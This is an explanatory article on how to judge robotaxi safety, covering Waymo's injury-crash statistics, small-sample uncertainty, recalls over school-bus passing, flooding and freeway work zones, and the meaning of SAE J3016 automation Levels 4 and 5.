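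Waymo's record supports the claim about fatal and serious-injury crashes combined, but not one about deaths alone. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless car from any company in the federal reports through the end of 2024, but the fleets had driven too few miles for that to mean much.

Simulations also give some reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Drivers who start fatal crashes are often drunk or speeding, and the software would be neither, so it should avoid most of those crashes. Waymo plans to publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes once its vehicles have driven enough miles to detect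 a difference.

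## What an average injury rate can hide

Waymo's reduction of about 80% in injury crashes is an average over all its streets, hours and software releases, and it includes only crashes that hurt someone. A fleet with the same average could still drive worse than people do in heavy rain, make a rare mistake that kills someone, or pass stopped school buses for months without hitting a child.

### Easy miles and hard miles

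Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles in suburbs and 10 million downtown. Human drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles in the suburbs and 4 downtown. The fleet has 0.3 in the suburbs and 5 downtown.

| Area | Fleet's miles | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Fleet's injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 90 million | 90 | 27 |
| Downtown | 10 million | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 100 million | 130 | 77 |

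The fleet has 41% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, but 25% more downtown. The comparison is fair because the human benchmark uses the same mix of miles. The average hides the downtown result because nine-tenths of the driving is elsewhere.

A change in where the cars drive can reverse the comparison. If the company expanded until half its miles were downtown, the same cars would have 265 injury crashes per 100 million miles, against 250 for human drivers. The fleet has a lower overall rate than human drivers only while less than about 41% of its miles are downtown.

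The fleet still prevents 53 injury crashes if people would otherwise have driven those miles, which is a good reason not to ban it everywhere. But a regulator could raise that number to 63 by keeping the fleet out of downtown, which would also spare pedestrians there the added risk.

Waymo's results by city don't show this pattern. By its own figures, it has 65% to 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in each of its five measured areas. But its published comparison doesn't separate day from night or wet roads from dry ones within each city.

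### Two crashes in Austin

In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, Waymo seems to have done worse than human drivers in Austin. Through 2024 its cars there had 3.60 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against 3.48 for human drivers. But Waymo's rate is based on only two crashes in 555,000 driverless miles. At the human rate it would have had 1.9.

Two crashes in 0.555 million miles are compatible with a wide range of true rates. A fleet that averaged 0.24 crashes over that distance would have two or more only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 7.2 would have two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both averages by the distance gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. At the bottom of that range, Waymo's crash rate would be one-eighth that of human drivers, and at the top it would be nearly four times theirs.

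Waymo's Austin crash rate is based on only two crashes. One fewer would have put it 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. Neither crash injured anyone, but that is also weak evidence, because human drivers would have averaged only 0.8 injury crashes over the same distance.

Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had. If an authority had removed the cars because of the 2024 figure, it would almost certainly have been reacting to chance.

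### Why "never worse anywhere" is hard to test

The Guard condition proposed by Families for Safe Streets, under which no domain may have a higher rate than human drivers, would repeatedly run into the Austin problem. Suppose a regulator divides a service into 20 small domains, and human drivers would average 0.5 injury crashes in each. A fleet that is 80% safer everywhere would average 0.1, but a single crash would put a domain at twice the human rate. The fleet has an 86% chance of at least one crash somewhere, so it would usually fail the condition even though its true rate is lower than the human rate in every domain.

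A fleet can also be dangerous in one of these small domains without having an injury crash there. If its true rate of injury crashes in that domain were three times the human rate, it would still have a 22% chance of having none.

Using larger domains and requiring statistically significant evidence of harm would reduce the false alarms but not eliminate them. With 20 separate tests at the usual 5% level, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers in every domain would fail at least one 64% of the time. Deaths are too rare for testing each domain to be practical. Showing an 80% reduction in fatal involvements takes about 290 million miles, and a domain with 5% of the fleet's driving would reach that only after the whole fleet had driven 5.8 billion miles.

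Writing in Changing Lanes, Andrew Miller, who supports the rule, worries that one unlucky incident in a small domain could disqualify a system everywhere, or that regulators could dismiss every such incident as noise. He adds that the test gets harder as the cars get safer, which is only partly right. A safer fleet needs more miles to measure its own injury rate precisely, but fewer to show that the rate is below the human one.

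He suggests that states with pooled technical staff could agree on one list of domains and publish it before anyone looks at the results, so that neither a company nor a regulator can redraw a boundary to suit the data. He also suggests that they could set a minimum amount of driving before a domain's record counts, and judge each domain by events more common than deaths, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving that hurts nobody.

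A fleet could be dangerous in a domain the whole time it was accumulating the minimum miles, so a limit on the number of cars there would have to protect people in the meantime. Common events can mislead, as all surrogate evidence can, because a domain with many scrapes may have few injuries. Austin may be an example. It had the highest rate of reported crashes among four Waymo cities in Jang's insurance study, but the lowest injury rate of Waymo's five areas in the company's own figures.

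Some groups, such as wheelchair users, may be too small in a given city for event counts of any kind to show whether a fleet endangers them. Families for Safe Streets also wants companies to show, before certification, that their cars detect people equally well regardless of skin tone, age, body type or mobility device. Developers can test this on a track without waiting for anyone to get hurt.

### New cities, freeways and snow

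An insurer pricing a fleet in a new city needs to know how well the fleet's record elsewhere applies there. In Jang's data, from June 2025 to April 2026, Waymo reported 2.90 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 6.98 in San Francisco, 7.23 in Los Angeles and 10.15 in Austin. The highest rate was 3.5 times the lowest, even though the cars belonged to one company and mostly ran one generation of software.

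The true spread between cities is probably smaller. Jang estimated each city's recent mileage from its share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven, which gives too many miles to Phoenix, where the service is oldest, and too few to Austin. The estimate for Austin is 7.3 million miles for the period. Waymo's totals imply that its cars had driven about 10.8 million miles there by the end of 2025 and drove another 10 million in the next six months. If the correct figure for the study period were 12 million, Austin's rate would be 6.2, below San Francisco's.

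To make a forecast for a new city, Jang divided seven cities into cells about 460 metres across and described each cell by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes. A neural network used these descriptions to measure how similar any two cities are. The forecast for a new city relies most on the Waymo cities it resembles.

| New city | Most similar Waymo city | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95% range | Forecast after a first million miles with no crashes | The same with three crashes |
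|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 | 0.30 | 2.13 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 | 0.65 | 1.76 |

The ranges are too wide to be much help to a regulator. The top of Miami's range is about 250 times the bottom. The central forecasts also look far too low, since all three are less than half of Waymo's rate in Phoenix, its best city. This is probably because they leave out the effect of the software version involved in 99% of the crashes, which multiplies the rate by about six in Jang's model. Including that effect would put the forecasts between 4 and 7, in line with the cities Waymo already serves.

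Denver has the narrowest range, but it deserves the least trust. Denver has snowy winters, while the model draws on Austin and Phoenix and has variables for rain and fog but none for snow. The method can measure uncertainty only about the differences it includes. Jang acknowledges that it may miss hazards specific to automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the records of the other three, models that let cities differ did much better than a single average for all cities. The elaborate similarity measure did no better than simpler ones, but a simulation suggested that researchers would need about 12 cities to tell whether it helps. Waymo now serves more than 12, so researchers may soon be able to repeat the test.

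Driverless cars can make new mistakes when they start driving on new types of road, as Waymo's did on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars in Phoenix driving past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five more times on 19 April. Brittany Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo's years on city streets could not have revealed the fault, because the cars never had to read a freeway closure there. The company stopped freeway service while it worked on a fix.

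Weather caused a similar failure on a road the cars already used. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The software could slow the car but still drive it into the standing water, with a risk of losing control. As a temporary remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

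### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two crashes harmed driverless programmes more than any crash rate did. Teoh and colleagues judge that these crashes were enough to lower public confidence and shut the programmes down.

In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road near Phoenix. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and couldn't predict her path. Brookings adds that the car's automatic braking was switched off, and that the safety driver, allegedly watching a television show on her phone, braked too late. Most carmakers then gave up plans to sell self-driving cars to the public and turned to taxi-like services.

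In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Cruise's cars "not safe for the public's operation" and found that the company had misrepresented the crash. Days later, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 it accepted a consent order from NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully.

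Neither crash was strong statistical evidence that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Human drivers in Waymo's urban areas are involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. If Uber's test cars had covered 3 million miles by then, a fleet as safe as those drivers would have had a 6% chance of at least one fatal crash over the same distance. That is grounds for suspicion, but it misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Cruise's two injury crashes in San Francisco were also too few to show whether its cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

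The investigations gave better reasons for stopping. At Uber, the software couldn't keep track of a person walking with a bicycle, the automatic braking was off, and the company relied on one person, who was bored, to catch mistakes. The same combination could have failed again with another pedestrian. Stopping was reasonable whatever the fleet's average injury rate, because investigators had identified a cause that nobody had yet fixed.

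The case against Cruise also rested on its conduct. A regulator without independent crash data relies on company reports, so a misleading account makes the injury rate less reliable. Cruise's cars also seem to have caused a larger share of their crashes than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues judged the Cruise car a definite or possible main contributor in 9 of its 41 police-reportable driverless crashes, and the Waymo car in 10 of 64, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

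Stopping a fleet leads to more injuries if the fleet is safer than the drivers who replace it. For Cruise the increase was tiny. Human drivers have about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, so its cars could not have prevented more than that. Waymo, by contrast, drives about 10 million miles in California every four weeks. If human drivers covered half that distance instead, they would be involved in about seven or eight injury crashes, compared with about three for Waymo. A four-week halt would therefore add roughly five, so a regulator would need a stronger reason to stop the whole fleet than to stop part of it, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways.

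The law professor Matthew Wansley expects automated cars to "make errors that human drivers would not make". Brookings describes a driverless car that ran into an articulated bus in 2023 because it didn't recognise one part of the bus. In 2021 a glitch shut down a test car's driving system, and the car rolled into a median strip.

People disagree about whether such errors deserve extra weight. One argument against it is that the victim of a software error is no worse off than the victim of a drunk driver, so a lower total means fewer people suffer. That seems right for counting past harm. But a strange error is more informative than a familiar one for predicting future harm, because it reveals a weakness that the human benchmark can't help us measure.

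### One fault in every car

One person's bad driving habit endangers people around one car, but a fault in a fleet's shared software affects every car at once. The clearest example so far is Waymo's school-bus fault, which its engineers traced to a single software release dated 20 August 2025.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software would sometimes classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the red lights were flashing or the stop arm was out. All 3,067 vehicles had the fault.

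Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, after they noticed that cars were passing more buses. Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it probably covered about 18 million miles with the fault. Police issued 12 citations, but nobody was hurt, so the fault did not raise the injury rate for that period.

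Mileage totals don't reveal such changes either. Jang's model treats each software release as a new risk, but the public crash reports label only three versions, and nearly all the crashes fall under one label. The reports therefore don't show whether a release introduced a fault or removed one.

The best reply is that a company can also correct a fault across its whole fleet at once. Waymo corrected more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, while nobody can correct every human driver who passes school buses. This advantage depends on the company finding the fault and on the correction working. The later recalls were just as broad, with the freeway recall covering 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA, and the flooding recall covering 3,791 (NHTSA, 2026). In both cases Waymo restricted where or when the cars drove before it had a permanent software fix.

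### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news and opened an inquiry on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Given how far the fleet had driven, the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

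The Austin school district had documented 19 violations before Waymo filed its recall. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had.

Waymo said it believed its November software made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district responded with five more incidents from that month, which it said happened after the update. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give that rate for human drivers or for Waymo.

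An incident on 12 January 2026 shows why that comparison matters and why the software correction wasn't enough. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. Three human-driven cars had already passed the bus, and a fourth followed. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and so did the car behind it.

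Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus therefore had human drivers. Waymo's car behaved better than any of them until a remote worker told it to go, so the incident is no evidence that Waymo's software is less safe for children than the drivers on that street. But Waymo deploys the software together with its remote staff, and the risk to children depends on both.

The violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another in Austin on 25 March. In November, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents under review had happened after Waymo said it had corrected every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six.

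Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging if it means the cars now stop, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a ticket. Violations per hundred buses encountered, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers, would be much better evidence.

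### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and was crossing quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

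An injury rate gives a serious crash the same weight as a rear-end bump that leaves a passenger with a sore neck. It also doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

Waymo argued that its car did better than a person would have. EVMagz reported that the company's model predicted a human driver would probably have hit the girl at about 14 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quoted William Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, who pointed out that Waymo's cars, unlike many people, keep to the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt her more.

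These replies concern how the car reacted once the girl appeared, but the federal investigation also covers what it did before. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA set out to examine whether the car had used appropriate caution in those surroundings and obeyed the posted limits (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

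A driver who sees children being dropped off may slow to 10 mph because one of them might run out. If Waymo's model has the human driver approach at the same speed as its car, it tests only the driver's reaction and leaves out that foresight. But many drivers wouldn't have slowed down. Waymo may well have a good defence if its car is compared with the average driver, but a careful and competent driver is a harder standard to meet. Neither federal agency had announced a finding by early December.

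### Stalled cars and blocked streets

A driverless car that stops because it can't interpret a situation rarely injures anyone directly, so stopping tends to lower its injury rate, even if traffic backs up behind it.

In December 2025 a major power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and the company temporarily suspended service. Like the faulty school-bus release, the power failure affected many cars at once. Human drivers can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and although some do it badly, they don't all fail at the same moment.

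The potential harm is greatest when a stalled car holds up an ambulance or a fire engine. If a patient dies because of the delay, the death goes into medical records, but no crash database links it to the car. Officials in San Francisco and Los Angeles raised the needs of emergency crews when they opposed California's August 2023 approval of commercial driverless service.

A company can fairly answer that human drivers also block fire engines, double-park and break down, and that stopping in an unclear situation is better than guessing. The sensible comparison would be minutes of delay to emergency vehicles per million miles, for both human drivers and driverless cars. San Francisco's proposed permits would limit such obstructions by driverless fleets, but nobody has a good figure for human drivers to compare with that limit.

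### Is a good injury rate enough?

Philip Koopman argues that a favourable injury rate is necessary but not sufficient for deployment. A company must also avoid shifting risk on to vulnerable people, drive without negligence, and correct known defects, even while its average stays better than the human one. Waymo's school-bus violations are the sort of case he has in mind. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he noted that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem and expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

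A strong reply to his argument is that any truly dangerous conduct will eventually injure someone, and the injury rate will then include it. By its own figures, Waymo already has 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had. If a regulator keeps such a fleet off the road because it breaks a traffic law, more pedestrians may be hurt. Extra conditions without numerical thresholds could also let people who dislike the cars block them.

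Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 school-bus violations, none of which led to a collision. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with a collision in as many as 12% of illegal passes (3 ÷ 25). It would take about 3,000 passes without a collision to show that fewer than one in a thousand leads to a child being hit, and no regulator should let a company collect that evidence. A law that makes everyone stop for school buses is useful because it can be enforced without that evidence.

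Families for Safe Streets proposes that persistent illegal driving should trigger a review, then suspension, then loss of permission to operate, even when nobody crashes. A regulator can count violations, so these triggers are less arbitrary than a general demand for safe behaviour. The first step can also be narrow. Austin's schools asked Waymo to stay away at pick-up and drop-off times, which would have removed most of the danger to their students while letting the cars run for the rest of the day.

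## What Level 4 and Level 5 mean in the SAE standard

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 in its published research, according to Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*. An autonomy level depends on how the developer meant the system to share the driving with people, and on where and when the system should work. It doesn't depend on how well the car drives, so Waymo's system kept its level while it had the school-bus fault.

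The levels come from J3016, a voluntary standard titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, a worldwide association of engineers, first issued it in 2014 and took most of the levels from a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before. The German scheme had no Level 5, so SAE added the distinction between Levels 4 and 5.

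SAE prepared the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization, and that edition is still current. The two bodies began work on a replacement in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

### Five questions

SAE sorts driving systems by how much of the *dynamic driving task* they perform. This task covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It leaves out decisions about where to go and when. Five questions then settle the level:

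1. Does the system continuously control either the steering or the speed?
2. Does it control both at once?
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there?
4. Does it also deal with its own failures, and with leaving the conditions it can handle?
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain?

A system starts at Level 0, and each "yes" to the first four questions raises it by one level. A car with only emergency braking stays at Level 0, because the braking acts only for a moment. A system that reaches Level 4 moves to Level 5 if the answer to the fifth question is "no", and otherwise stays at Level 4.

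| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Dealing with failures | Works only within a domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | No |

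At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a person has to watch the road the whole time and correct its mistakes. At Level 3 the person can stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request to give them time.

Nobody has to be ready to take over at Level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the NewlyPossible website, explains that a person might have to drive to maintain safety at Level 3, but to reach the destination at Level 4. If a private car has a Level 4 system that works only on freeways, and its owner is asleep when the freeway ends, the car has to stop safely by itself. The owner will arrive late, but his being asleep doesn't put anyone in danger.

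### The minimal risk condition

When a Level 4 or 5 system fails, or a Level 4 system reaches the edge of its domain, it must be able to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A driverless city taxi with a serious fault might turn on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help.

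J3016 lets a car stop in its own lane instead of pulling over, depending on the fault and the surroundings. The Waymo cars that stopped when San Francisco's traffic lights went out may therefore have met the definition, even though they blocked the vehicles behind them. The definition covers the risk of a crash but not delays to an ambulance.

Some failures, such as the loss of both main and backup power, disable the automated driving system. The vehicle may have a separate mechanism that then brakes it to a stop wherever it is. SAE does not consider this mechanism when assigning a level, because the level describes the automated driving system, which is no longer working.

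### What a level is not

J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of performance. SAE gives the example of a system that occasionally relies on a remote person to take over after a failure. An observer may fairly classify it as Level 3 rather than Level 4, but may not conclude from this that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe". Likewise, a fleet could meet the definition of Level 4 and still injure more people per mile than human drivers do.

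SAE International states that no test or set of tests can conclusively verify a system's level, so manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed the system to do. A Level 3 system is still Level 3 when the person in the driver's seat has fallen asleep and can't respond to a request to take over. A Level 4 system on a test car is still Level 4 when a safety driver has to supervise it. If Motional designed its system for Level 4, its cars in Las Vegas were already Level 4 in March, when they had a person behind the wheel, and removing that person in December did not change the level.

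This gives a company a lot of freedom in choosing a label, but some labels would still be wrong. An outsider could show that a Level 4 label was wrong with evidence that the company's remote staff had to take over after failures, but not with a bad crash record. *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the stated level and domain as the developer's promise to the public. On that view, a company whose Level 4 car drives into a hazard has broken its promise, but the level it promised is still Level 4.

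SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers name categories and don't rank them. A Level 2.5 therefore can't exist, and Level 4 isn't better than Level 3. For example, the driverless airport shuttles that have run on enclosed tracks for decades are Level 4, but a Level 3 system that drives in ordinary traffic in bad weather needs much more advanced technology.

SAE doesn't consistently follow its own rule. The same document refers to "higher levels" of automation and describes a "step-wise progression" through them, so it is partly understandable that readers treat the levels as ordered steps.

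The levels also apply to individual features, so one car can have features at different levels. A driver might use Level 1 cruise control on the way to a shop, then get out and let a Level 4 parking feature find a space.

### Two scales in one

SAE acknowledges that J3016 combines two separate things. One is the role left to the human, and the other is the range of conditions in which the system works. An adaptive cruise control might work only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at any speed, and the driver's job would be the same in each case. For simplicity, SAE put both on a single scale. Laid out separately, they look like this:

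| What the person must do | System works in limited conditions | System works wherever a typical driver could |
|---|---|---|
| Do part of the steering or speed control, and watch the road | Level 1 | No separate level |
| Watch the road and correct the system | Level 2 | No separate level |
| Take over on request | Level 3 | No separate level |
| Nothing | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Each step from Level 1 to Level 4 takes some work away from the person. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 changes only the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself, since everyone on board is already a passenger at Level 4.

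The number 4 alone is therefore a poor guide to a car's abilities. Level 4 covers both a feature that parks cars at walking pace and a taxi that crosses San Francisco in rush hour. SAE addresses this by giving the level and the operational design domain together, a pair it calls a *usage specification*.

### Hard cases at the border

A Level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in any road conditions, that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage in an ordinary car. Within that region, its design can't restrict it by place, weather or time of day. J3016 covers most of the cases below directly, and the others follow from its definitions.

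| Case | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A car can drive on every American road but may not cross into Canada or Mexico for legal reasons | 5 | The limit doesn't come from the technology |
| A car designed to drive everywhere can't cope with one particular road | 5 | One failure doesn't change the design intent |
| A car pulls over in a white-out, on glare ice or at a flooded road, and waits | 5 | Human drivers couldn't manage these conditions either |
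| A taxi service covers every city but closes in snow that people can drive in | 4 | The weather limits it and not them |
| A shuttle runs between airport terminals on an enclosed track | 4 | It needs no driver, but it works only on that track |

The exception for legal borders is hard to apply. SAE reasons that a car confined to the United States by law, or because the company sees no profit in going further, is still technically capable of driving elsewhere. But in a footnote SAE also accepts that a company may set its operational design domain for business reasons, such as revenue or managing risk. Suppose a developer had a car that could drive anywhere in America but ran taxis in only 15 cities because the others wouldn't be profitable. The car is Level 4 if the developer defines those cities as its operational design domain, but Level 5 if limiting service to them is only a business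 choice.

The Level 5 interpretation fits SAE's reasoning better, because SAE classifies a system by what it can do. However, the public sees the system operate only in the 15 cities and would have to trust the company's claims about everywhere else.

A legal limit can also have a technical cause. In November 2026 California temporarily banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. A company in this position couldn't honestly use SAE's exception, because the state made the rule in response to how the cars drove.

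The phrase "typically skilled human driver" is vague too, and SAE doesn't define it. Many drivers in Denver can handle snow that would keep a driver in Atlanta at home, so a car that stops in two inches of snow might qualify as Level 5 in Atlanta but not in Denver. SAE's example of a Level 5 car can use all mapped American roads that people can drive on. People can also drive on new streets that aren't mapped yet, so SAE seems to tolerate small gaps between what a Level 5 car and a human driver can do.

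### Waymo and the floods

Flooding has tested both the limits on where and when Waymo's Level 4 cars operate and their ability to handle trouble without a human driver. On 20 April 2026, an empty car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported. Waymo suspended service in the city. On 20 May another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, and the next day Waymo halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. The suspensions had reached six cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

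J3016 lists flooded roads among the conditions that a Level 5 system doesn't have to handle, as long as it stops safely and waits. But a service that closes across a whole city because some streets might flood, while people can still drive on most of them, has a weather limit that human drivers don't have. That kind of limit is typical of Level 4. Waymo doesn't claim Level 5, so it has never needed the exception for floods.

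A pause in San Francisco on 23 November was a less clear case. Waymo stopped its Bay Area service ahead of storms and very high tides, while the mayor and other officials were asking everyone to avoid nonessential travel. But the mayor also suggested that people run their errands that Monday, so he evidently expected them to be able to drive.

The floods raise a more serious doubt about Level 4 itself, because J3016 describes Level 4 features as designed to monitor and enforce their own limits. NHTSA says the San Antonio car detected the danger and kept going. The Atlanta car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any of the flash-flood alerts that Waymo uses to plan its service, so the car had to recognise the hazard without them.

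These were failures at something a Level 4 system is supposed to do, but they don't move Waymo to a lower level, because the level depends on what the system is designed to do. Narrowing the domain, as Waymo did after the San Antonio incident, doesn't lower the level either, and even a service that never ran in rain would still be Level 4.

Waymo resumed passenger service in San Antonio in September after improving how its cars detect floodwater and how it responds to changing weather, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November and held up traffic. If they stopped because they had recognised the water, they did what Level 4 requires, even though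 they blocked traffic.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that pausing was right in the short term, but that a taxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world does. Waymo could meet that requirement without reaching Level 5. Engadget notes that the company's sixth-generation system can handle more extreme winter weather but is still Level 4 because it has defined limits.

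### Remote assistance and remote driving

The 2021 edition of J3016 distinguishes two kinds of remote help. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, called this one of the more important changes.

In *remote assistance*, the system still does all the driving, and a distant person advises it when it meets a situation it can't manage. For example, the assistant might give a car a new path around unannounced roadworks. If a car stops for an object in its lane, the assistant might see through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to proceed.

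In *remote driving*, a person at a distance does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking, and can overrule the system. SAE doesn't count this as automation.

Remote assistance is compatible with Level 4 because the car's safety isn't supposed to depend on it. If the connection drops while a car is waiting for advice about roadworks, the car stays where it is and the passenger is delayed. A system that relies on a remote person to take control when it fails is Level 3, even with no one in the car. If the connection drops after such a failure, there could be nobody driving. The 2021 edition of J3016 allows for a Level 3 vehicle without a driver on board, which earlier editions didn't.

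A vehicle is still Level 4 if a person drives it remotely after the system has made it safe. SAE gives the example of a delivery vehicle on a closed campus that develops a fault and parks itself at the side of the road. A remote driver then takes it back to its yard.

So the help that Waymo's remote staff give its cars doesn't count against Level 4, as long as they only advise.

J3016 bases its definitions on who does the driving, though a remote adviser can still cause a dangerous mistake. In January, a remote adviser's wrong answer led a Waymo car in Austin to pass a school bus. Under J3016, that answer was remote assistance to a Level 4 car, because the system was doing all the driving.

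## Does the difference between Level 4 and Level 5 matter in practice?

Several people who build or write about driverless vehicles think it hardly matters. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi already does no driving, so Level 5 would only add more roads and more kinds of weather. Combined with the injury rate, their case runs like this:

1. The public cares how much harm a vehicle does per mile on the roads where it drives.
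2. A vehicle's level gives no information about its harm per mile.
3. A service only has to cover the roads its customers use.
4. Regulators and riders should therefore look at the injury rate and the operational design domain, and ignore the level.

Most advocates of Level 4 mainly argue that a driverless service can be useful on only some roads. The technology writer Brad Templeton argued in *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful* (2016) that a car able to drive with nobody inside makes most of the interesting uses possible, and he called Level 5 "academic". The technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote in *Steps to autonomous cars* (2018) that nobody can say when driverless cars will arrive without saying where, because Phoenix is easier to drive in than San Francisco, which is easier than Naples. He added that highways make up 80–90% of a long-haul lorry's mileage,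 so automating only highway driving is worthwhile. Torc, which develops driverless lorries, calls Level 5 science fiction and considers Level 4 enough for freight. Torc has a Level 4 product to sell, but John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, also told a Wall Street Journal panel in 2018 that he wasn't sure anyone would ever reach Level 5.

Some of these critics hold Level 5 to a harder standard than SAE does. Templeton's example is a safari guide who chased a leopard off the road and through streambeds. Torc's examples include a tornado, Godzilla and the middle of Bangalore. Jennifer Sensiba argued in CleanTechnica's *True Level 5 Autonomy Isn’t Possible, & Nobody Really Even Wants That* that a car with no limits may be impossible, and that good human drivers have limits too.

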